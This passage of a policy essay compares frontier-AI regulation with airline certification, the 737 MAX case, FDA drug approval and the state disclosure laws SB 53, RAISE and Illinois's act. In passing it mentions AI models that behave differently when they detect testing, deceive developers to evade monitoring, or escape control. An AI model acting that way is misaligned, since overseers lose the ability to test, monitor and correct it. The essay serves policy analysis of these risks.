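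Federal fare control did not apply to flights within a state, so California provided a comparison. In 1965 the legal scholar Michael Levine found that Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 to fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The cheapest ticket from Boston to Washington, only 59 miles farther, cost $24.65 on the same type of aircraft. The Californian route was the busiest in the world, which helped keep costs down. But the economist Theodore Keeler estimated that the board's fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 per cent higher than they would have been under competition.

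### The Airline Deregulation Act

In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the board's failings. That year the board let charter airlines compete with regulated ones and let American Airlines cut fares by up to 45 per cent. The Library of Congress (2022) describes these tests as successful. The economist Alfred Kahn became the board's chairman in 1977 and loosened its controls further.

In October 1978 Congress passed the *Airline Deregulation Act*, which directed the board to place "maximum reliance on competitive market forces". Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act* explains that an applicant had to be "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service, but no longer had to prove that the public needed it. The board lost its power over fares in 1983 and closed in 1985. The Act also stated that deregulation should not lower the standard of air safety,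 and required an annual report on whether it had.

Congress barred the states from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services. This is a precedent for preempting state AI laws, but an awkward one for supporters of the 2025 moratorium on those laws. Airlines still had to obey federal safety rules, and the moratorium included nothing comparable. Much of the evidence for airline deregulation also came from states that had been free to regulate differently from the federal government.

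### Fares and competition after 1978

Average fares per mile, adjusted for inflation, fell by 2.0 per cent a year in the decade after 1978. Supporters of deregulation often cite such figures, but Borenstein and Rose point out that fares had fallen by 2.1 per cent a year in the previous decade.

A better method is to estimate what regulated fares would have been. The government still updates the board's last fare formula, and actual fares in 2011 were about 26 per cent below the formula fare, which implies that passengers gained roughly $31 billion that year. However, the formula assumes that planes fly 55 per cent full, and by 2011 they were 83 per cent full. Spreading the cost of each flight over the extra passengers lowers the formula fare by 27 per cent, which eliminates the estimated gain.

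That correction is fair only if regulated airlines would have filled their planes equally well, and their record suggests they would not have. A stronger reason to lower the estimate is that airlines were already selling coach tickets at about 15 per cent below the formula in 1977. This alone would remove about half the gain, though the board had begun to relax its controls by then. Deregulation very probably made flying cheaper, but estimates of how much depend heavily on guesses about what the board would have done. Not everyone benefited, since nearly a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the formula fare.

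The effect on entry is much clearer. By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 established ones, though only two of the newcomers were still flying three decades later. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and two equal firms score 0.5. The average route scored about 0.55 in 1980, 0.41 in 1986 and 0.46 around 2010. Mergers, frequent-flyer schemes and the dominance of single airlines at large airports reversed part of the early fall in concentration. A government that opens a market may therefore still need competition law to keep it competitive.

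### Accidents after 1978

Critics feared that airlines under pressure to cut fares would also cut maintenance. This was a reasonable worry, since there is some evidence that less profitable airlines have more accidents.

The economists Richard McKenzie and William Shughart looked for such an effect in deaths per billion passenger miles on the major airlines from 1964 to 1986 and found none. McKenzie's article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also describes a study by Nancy Rose, who projected the 1955 to 1977 accident trend forward. Actual accident rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to her projection or slightly below it. Her test is more informative because it uses accident rates, while one large crash can dominate a year's deaths.

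These studies are good evidence that a government can stop setting fares without making flying more dangerous. They cannot show how much the safety rules contributed to safety, because those rules stayed in force throughout. Airlines might have neglected safety more if nobody had inspected them.

### How certification works

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers the design. The manufacturer must show through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published standards. For example, everyone must be able to leave a full aircraft within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. No single fault may cause a catastrophe, and FAA guidance sets the acceptable chance of any catastrophic failure at about one in a billion per flight hour. If the design meets the standards, the law requires the FAA to issue the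 certificate.

The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, so it must show that its factory can reliably build aircraft that match the approved design. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

An airline must show the Department of Transportation that it has competent managers, enough money and a record of obeying the law. The FAA separately checks its manuals, maintenance and training, and watches it operate test flights. Airline pilots must pass written, flight and medical exams, qualify on the type of aircraft they fly, and normally have at least 1,500 hours of flying experience.

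The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificates it issues, and in an emergency it can do so immediately. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, and then to a federal court. The FAA can also ground every aircraft of one type or order owners to repair a defect.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. A unit inside Boeing represents the FAA and is supposed to be independent of the company's managers. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included the plans covering new flight-control software called MCAS.

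Boeing was under pressure to match Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The new model's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. The MCAS software pushed the nose back down, but it relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

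*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed the model's two crashes on design flaws, Boeing's lack of openness and Boeing's capture of the FAA. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The staff replied that if two compliant planes could crash within five months, the rules were defective.

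The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The arrangement also did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough.

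Delegation alone does not explain the disaster. The FAA had delegated work for decades, and in the 20 years before 2018 the death rate per passenger on American commercial flights fell by 95 per cent, according to FAA figures that the Senate Commerce Committee cites. Delegation became dangerous when the FAA no longer knew enough to notice what Boeing had failed to explain. The committee's investigators found that, even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

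The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and in December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf. The smaller MAX 7 first flew in March 2018 but was not certified until August 2026. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) describes years of extra testing and design changes before the approval. AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay to the new law, though Boeing also had to solve technical problems, including an engine anti-ice system that could overheat.

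The FAA then certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that it is the first airliner to meet the Act's full requirements, and that airlines must update their existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

The FAA still lets Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, though it suspended that authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It returned part of the work in September 2025 and the rest in July 2026. For eight months before the full return, the FAA and Boeing had issued certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable under both. Alternating was a sensible way to test whether a company could be trusted to inspect finished aircraft, but it didn't test the assessment of designs, which is where the MCAS failure occurred.

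### The four questions applied to airlines

The old Civil Aeronautics Board fails all the tests of a free market. It set prices, shut out new national airlines and awarded routes case by case, sometimes giving profitable routes to weak airlines to keep them in business. It also fails the comparison of costs and benefits, since passengers' fares covered the cost of half-empty planes and the airlines gained little.

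Certified airlines set their own fares and decide how many flights to run. Entering the market is expensive, but it is open to American companies that meet published conditions, and they can challenge a refusal in court. Foreign airlines still may not carry passengers between American cities, but that rule protects American airlines from competition and has little to do with safety.

Safety regulators do sometimes control quantities. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the MAX. The limit was still 38 aircraft a month in September 2025, according to the Lynnwood Times. The cap was an order to one company, the kind of discretion that Hayek distrusted, though it responded to specific defects and was meant to be temporary. It probably mattered more to Boeing than the $3.1 million in fines that the FAA sought for alleged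 safety violations around that time (Fortune, 2025).

The benefits of certification have almost certainly outweighed its drawbacks, which include the delays to the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Nobody can say how much of the 95 per cent fall in the death rate it caused, because better engines, radar and training also helped, and airlines have their own reasons to prevent crashes.

### What carries over to AI

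The history of airlines shows that strict safety rules need not lead to government control of prices and entry. A government could likewise test AI models for dangerous abilities without setting developers' prices or limiting their number.

However, frontier AI developers are more like Boeing than like airlines. Starting an airline takes a few leased planes, while developing an airliner costs billions of dollars, and Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large ones. The rush of new airlines after 1978 is therefore weak evidence of how many companies would build frontier models under light rules.

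The MAX is also a warning for AI regulation because AI developers, like Boeing, know far more about their products than any official does. A regulator would have to rely on developers or outside experts for much of the testing, and it would need enough expertise of its own to notice when a developer left something out.

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. In 2017, the safest year on record at the time, 12.2 people died for every billion passengers on scheduled flights worldwide. Engineers can test an aircraft part until it breaks and estimate how often it will fail. There is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is, and a standard of one catastrophe per billion hours of use would mean little if no test could show whether a model met it. Unlike an aircraft part, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

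Aircraft designs also change slowly. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was still a version of it. AI developers release new models every few months, often with abilities that earlier ones lacked. If certifying an AI model took as long as certifying the MAX 7, the model would be obsolete long before anyone could buy it. A quicker process would constantly have to handle new technology, which the FAA's guidance failed to do with MCAS.

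Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. Learning from accidents is much less acceptable for frontier AI, whose worst accidents could be far larger. The FAA could also ground every Boeing 737 MAX in the United States with one order, but no regulator can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded.

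## Medicines: official approval before sale

In the United States, a company may not sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. People who want the government to license AI models often cite this system as an example. Under it, companies can choose their research and set most of their prices, but officials can keep a product off the market.

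### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a possible drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before testing it on people, the company must send the FDA the animal results, a plan for the trials, and a statement of which condition and patients the drug is for. An ethics board must also approve the plan. The trials may begin if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days.

Phase I trials give the drug to a small number of volunteers to find a suitable dose and spot immediate side effects. Phase II and III trials test whether it works in larger groups of people who have the disease. The company then submits its results, proposed label and manufacturing methods to the FDA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018), reviewers consider whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the proposed use, and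 they normally want two well-controlled trials that show it works. A standard review takes about ten months, and the target for priority drugs is six. If the FDA rejects a drug, it must list the deficiencies, and the company can ask for a hearing.

A trial of a few thousand people can easily miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000, so monitoring continues after approval. Companies must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning about them. The FDA received 1.2 million reports of possible side effects in 2016, though many had nothing to do with the drug. The agency can require new studies or stronger warnings, and can take a drug off the market.

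### The 1962 amendments

A 1938 law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, and allowed them to sell it if the agency did not object in time. Companies did not have to prove that the drug worked, and almost nobody supervised their tests on people.

Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market because she thought the company had not tested it properly. But Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that American doctors had already received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. The doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. They gave it to about 20,000 patients, and ten deformed babies were born as a result.

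Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. These required companies to prove that a drug was effective, put human trials under FDA supervision, and removed the time limit on the agency's decisions. The paperwork grew. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* calls it ironic that a safety disaster led to a rule about effectiveness. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think thalidomide would also have passed the new tests. Both are reasonable objections to the effectiveness rule, but they leave out the supervision of human trials, which dealt directly with how thalidomide had reached Americans.

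### What the market still decides

Companies, not the FDA, choose which diseases to study. According to the National Academies, a company asks to begin human trials when a compound looks reasonably safe, active and commercially promising. Investors decide how much to risk and lose their money if the drug fails.

The FDA doesn't control prices either, as the leaflet *How the FDA Regulates and Approves Drugs* notes. Companies set their own prices and negotiate discounts with insurers. The main exception is Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, which began paying government-negotiated prices for ten drugs in January 2026. Those negotiations are economic regulation, but a separate law created them, and the FDA had approved drugs for decades before they began.

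A patent gives the inventor of a drug a temporary monopoly. When it expires, other companies can sell generic copies. Since 1984 they have only had to show that their copy has the same active ingredient and acts the same way in the body, without repeating the original trials. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, notes that generics fill about 90 per cent of American prescriptions. He cites an FDA finding that generics sold for 6 per cent less than the brand-name drug when one was on the market, 48 per cent less when there were two and 56 per cent less when there were three.

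Slow approval can delay competition from generic drugs. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on a generic, but in 2015 the median approval took 42 months. In 2017 the agency began to give priority to drugs with few competitors, and approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Over the next two years, drug prices fell by 1.5 per cent relative to other prices, after rising by 3.7 per cent in the previous two.

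Mulligan, who worked in the White House for part of that period, sees this as a sign that easier entry lowered drug prices. He is probably right, but other causes must have mattered too, because prices fell even faster in the following two years, when approvals had dropped back to 61 a month.

### Peltzman's study of new drugs

The best-known attack on the 1962 amendments is Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman, an economist, set out to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without them.

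He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, N*, which depends on how many prescriptions doctors write and how much people spend on doctors. If N drugs already exist, companies close part of the gap each year:

n = k(N* − N)

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year and k is the share of the gap that companies close. Peltzman estimated the model on data from 1948 to 1962 and found that k was about two-thirds and that the model explained 80 per cent of the variation in new drugs. When he applied it to the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced 16.

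Peltzman found little evidence that the missing drugs would have been useless. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for drugs introduced before then should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. It fell only slightly more than demand for drugs introduced after 1962. He put the money wasted on one year's new drugs at $0.4 million in their first year on sale, compared with a net benefit to patients of about $43 million. Overall, he estimated that the 1962 amendments cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

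Peltzman also checked these results against expert opinion. California's list of drugs for patients on public assistance included 43 per cent of the drugs introduced between 1946 and 1962, but only 29 per cent of those introduced between 1964 and 1970. The experts who compiled the list evidently did not think the older drugs were worse.

The study has three serious weaknesses. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that fall, but it rests on only 15 years of data and leaves out the possibility that scientists were running out of easy discoveries. Drug research also became less productive in the 1960s in Britain, which did not adopt the American law, though the decline there was smaller. Peltzman's comparison with Britain still suggests that the amendments had a large effect, since the flow of new drugs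 in America fell by 54 per cent relative to Britain's.

Peltzman's estimate of waste also depends on doctors learning from experience. A patient who gets better after taking a pill might have recovered anyway, and Seidman points out that doctors learn little about a drug without large controlled experiments. If they never discover that a drug is useless, they keep prescribing it, and Peltzman's method counts it as a good one. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had come onto the market between 1938 and 1962 and found roughly 30 per cent of them ineffective. Many were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman's main estimates left out, but the figure is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that waste was trivial.

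Finally, the article leaves out safety. Peltzman considered it in a longer study, where he had to guess how often disasters like thalidomide would happen without the amendments.

### Delay, user fees and the fear of approving a bad drug

By the late 1980s the FDA often took two years or more to review a drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Reviews became much faster. Mulligan cites research by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, who found in 2008 that the reforms greatly benefited patients with little loss of safety.

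Also in 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of their data. The fees now pay for more than half of the agency's work on human drugs, so the FDA depends on money from the companies whose products it judges. Additional funding also doesn't always speed up approval. After Congress introduced similar fees for generics in 2012, the median approval time rose by ten months.

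The economist Milton Friedman thought the delays ultimately came from officials' incentives. *Free to Choose* (1980), which he wrote with Rose Friedman, argues that even a conscientious FDA official will tend to be too cautious. An official who approves a drug that kills people will be named in the newspapers, but hardly anyone will know if the official delays a drug that would have saved just as many, because the families of those who died can't tell that it would have saved them.

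This is a good argument, and it applies to any regulator that can block a product, but it doesn't show that every standard is too strict. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to calculate the best standard for different diseases. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will appear to work. They found that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, was about 25 per cent. For prostate cancer it was below 2 per cent, so the usual standard was slightly too lax.

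The harm that approval prevents is also easy to miss. Roughly four in ten drugs that enter Phase III trials are never submitted for approval, even though they looked promising in earlier tests. Without a legal requirement for large trials, companies would have sold some of those drugs.

### Friedman's case for abolishing approval

Friedman concluded that the government should abolish drug approval, because he thought the excessive caution came from the FDA's basic design rather than bad management. Companies would still have good reasons to test their products, because a drug that killed people would ruin their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. Doctors could also rely on private organisations to certify drugs.

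The main reply is that buyers know far less about medicines than sellers do. Patients leave the choice to doctors, who don't bear the side effects and get much of their information from manufacturers. Seidman reports that in Latin America, where the rules were looser, companies made bigger claims for their drugs and gave fewer warnings. Doctors who can't tell good drugs from bad ones may come to distrust them all, like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market. Credible testing can therefore make a market larger.

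Peltzman recognised this possibility in a footnote, noting that a private certifier might fail because doctors could share its findings without paying for them and would doubt a certifier that drug companies paid. If the 1962 amendments had solved this problem, demand for new drugs could have risen enough to outweigh the cost of compliance, and companies would have introduced more of them. In fact, companies introduced fewer new drugs after the amendments. The market had not collapsed before 1962 either, although the safety reviews required since 1938 may have helped to sustain trust.

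Buyers' ignorance about drugs is a clearer reason for credible testing than for a ban on untested drugs. The FDA could certify drugs and let companies sell uncertified ones with a clear warning, similar to what Hayek suggested for doctors' titles.

Something close to this already exists, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has never reviewed. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such uses made up about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs, and that nearly three-quarters of these had little or no scientific support. Friedman's supporters can argue that patients benefit from this freedom. The figures also suggest that often nobody runs a trial when companies can sell a drug for some purpose without one.

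Companies are not very reliable about testing drugs they already sell. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of 85 studies that companies had agreed to carry out on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. This is probably the best practical argument for approval before sale, because a company that cannot sell its drug until the trial is finished has a strong reason to finish it.

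### How free the market for medicines is

Drug approval does not control prices, and its published criteria apply to every company. But it restricts entry more than most safety rules do. A company cannot sell a drug anywhere in the United States until the FDA approves it, whereas under a disclosure rule it could still try to convince customers after failing to convince an official. The required trials can also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, although many small companies raise the money from investors or sell their drug to a larger firm.

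Approving a drug also involves more discretion than certifying an aircraft, because FDA reviewers must judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Hearings and court review limit that discretion. Requiring safety tests has very probably been worthwhile. The case for requiring proof of effectiveness is less clear, and it looks weakest for fatal diseases with no good treatment.

### An "FDA for AI"

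OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, and similar proposals followed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for a system like the FDA's that would weigh the risks and benefits of AI before large-scale release. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for advanced models, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a bill. Other proposals would require a licence to train a model or to run a large data centre.

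Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as compulsory testing combined with an official's power to block the product based on the results. A law that requires tests but lets the company release the model regardless of the results doesn't count.

They doubt this approach would work for frontier AI yet, mainly because of what the tests would have to measure. A drug trial measures a defined outcome for a defined use in a defined group of patients, such as whether a pill lowers blood pressure in adults who have had a stroke. Reviewers can compare the patients who took the pill with those who didn't and calculate the chance of liver damage. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and its users include schoolchildren, programmers and criminals. Many of the outcomes that worry people most have never happened, so reviewers would have no data on how often they occur.

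Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, and AI testers can likewise test only for the dangers they think of.

A drug also stays the same after approval, so the FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same molecule. But developers and customers constantly modify AI models, by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and it is unclear how large a change should require a new approval. A failed drug on a shelf is fairly harmless, while someone could steal an unreleased model and use it, so officials might need to approve the training of a model as well as its release.

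The comparison works better for narrow products. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, such as programs that look for signs of a stroke in brain scans. These have a defined use, and doctors can check the results. A regulator could test a general model for a specific danger, such as whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon. That test would be useful, but officials would not learn from it whether the model was safe in general, or what the public would lose if they blocked it.

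Carpenter and Ezell don't think these problems are permanent. When drug regulation began in 1906, officials had no power to block most products. They gained that power as scientists learned how to run good trials. AI regulators could start with reporting requirements and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, that the worst accidents could happen before regulators have learned enough.

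### Legal obstacles to licensing AI

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would accept a licensing system. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, so the paper is sympathetic to licensing, but it still identifies several obstacles.

Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license AI models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and no agency has such permission for AI licensing. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require reports from AI developers, is meant to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher consider the Act a risky basis for restricting the release of software.

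The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a harder problem. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech when people use it to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher think this reasoning probably protects the algorithms engineers write but not a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that no human can read as a message. They also expect courts to protect the text that people produce with AI models. Requiring a licence to release a model could then count as a "prior restraint", a restriction on speech before it happens.

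Courts allow licences that affect speech if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Hayek set similar conditions for an acceptable licence. If a court decided that the safety tests targeted the content of speech, the government would also have to show that the tests were narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this for biological weapons, but they are less sure about the loss of human control over AI, which some judges may find too speculative.

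Writing the rules also takes time. A major federal regulation can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more days in a second review. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. The criteria could be out of date before they took effect. Congress could exempt an AI agency from some of these steps, but developers and the public would then have less chance to point out mistakes.

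An AI licence would severely restrict entry even if it left prices free and were open to every developer. Its criteria would also be hard to make as general as the FDA's. Without an agreed measure of safety, officials would have to rely more on their own opinion of each model, and developers could not know in advance what they had to prove. Some critics consider the informal control that federal officials exercised over model releases in 2026 even worse than an FDA, which at least publishes its standards. Licensing will be easier to defend if researchers learn to measure the dangers. Until then, the case for it depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is and on whether officials could recognise a dangerous model by testing it.

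## California, New York and Illinois: published safety plans and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure rules for frontier AI rather than an approval system like the one for medicines. California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are due to take effect in January 2027, unless Congress overrides them first.

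The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws as sharing a core of transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. Much of their wording is identical, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the states may have coordinated deliberately.

### Who must publish what

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. About 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed could do that much computing in 100 days. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

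A large developer must publish a safety plan for catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

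The plan must explain how the company tests for these dangers, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides what the plan contains, and none of the states sets a maximum level of risk or prescribes a test. But the company must follow its published plan, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. If the company materially changes the plan, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

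A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and say how far outside testers were involved. A smaller company that trains a frontier model only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. It must still report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would not face them.

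| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for safety plans and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

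New York and Illinois forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials refuse it because they think a model is dangerous, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The developers also share the cost of running the scheme. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the duties there could grow without another vote in the legislature.

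### Which incidents count

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer must report the theft of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights without causing death or injury, none of the three laws would require a report. An AI agent that caused $200 million of damage on its own would probably not trigger one either, because the threshold for property damage is $1 billion. However, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if no harm results, when the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

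When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Otherwise, California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's deadline a marked departure from California's. In practice, any developer that serves the whole country will have to meet the 72-hour deadline from January. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI has described this kind of influence as reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a national standard.

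The public will not see the individual reports, which all three states exempt from their public records laws. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Secrecy makes companies more willing to describe a security failure in detail, but it stops customers from comparing developers' records.

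### How the laws became milder

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, which became the basis for SB 53. An early version of the new bill required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give what the California Assembly called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final bill left out the audits. Late changes also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis.

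New York also weakened its legislation. Its original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also included an audit, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations in which the industry had great influence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that strict bills have failed across the country, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

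Illinois then restored the audit requirement. Its bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Much of the technology industry lobbied against it, but OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills elsewhere, endorsed it.

Stigler would have looked for a selfish motive. OpenAI already published a safety plan and paid for outside testing, so the law would require little new from it while making its less careful rivals do the same. This advantage may well have influenced the company. But rivals can comply without giving up a product or a customer, so the law is a poor way to keep them out of the market.

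### Early experience in California

Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for California's SB 53 in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control, and describes how the company protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Legislators had noted in the law that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. The law mainly makes these promises enforceable.

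In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's safety plan required safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with that rating, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous.

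SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague safety plans, because a company that promises a specific test by a specific date can be fined for missing it, while one that promises "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to show in violation. Someone has to read the plans and complain when they get vaguer. Companies must publish and justify material changes, which helps critics compare each version with the last.

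Employees may notice a broken promise sooner than outsiders do. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and normally share the reports with their directors every quarter.

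The Illinois audits could settle some of these disputes. Auditors will see the unredacted documents and report on whether the company has substantially complied. They will not judge whether the plan is good enough, just as an accountant auditing a company does not judge whether it is a good investment. The law forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer, as well as fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, as with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

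Financial auditing has the same weakness. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and by creating a board to inspect auditors, but the Illinois law creates no such board.

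### What securities law achieved

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, the oldest large test of compulsory disclosure. Since 1933, an American company that sells new shares to the public has had to publish audited accounts and a description of its business and risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission checks whether the information is complete, not whether the shares are worth buying. Some states let officials make that judgement. In 1980, Massachusetts stopped its residents from buying shares in Apple's first public sale because officials thought it too risky.

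In a 1964 article, George Stigler tested whether the 1933 law had helped investors. He compared large new share issues by industrial companies from 1923 to 1928 with similar issues from 1949 to 1955, following their prices relative to the market average for five years. If the law had stopped companies from selling worthless shares to ignorant buyers, the later issues should have done better. In both periods, new common stock fell by about a fifth relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did significantly better in the third and fourth years, but not in the fifth. Stigler concluded that the law had done investors little good.

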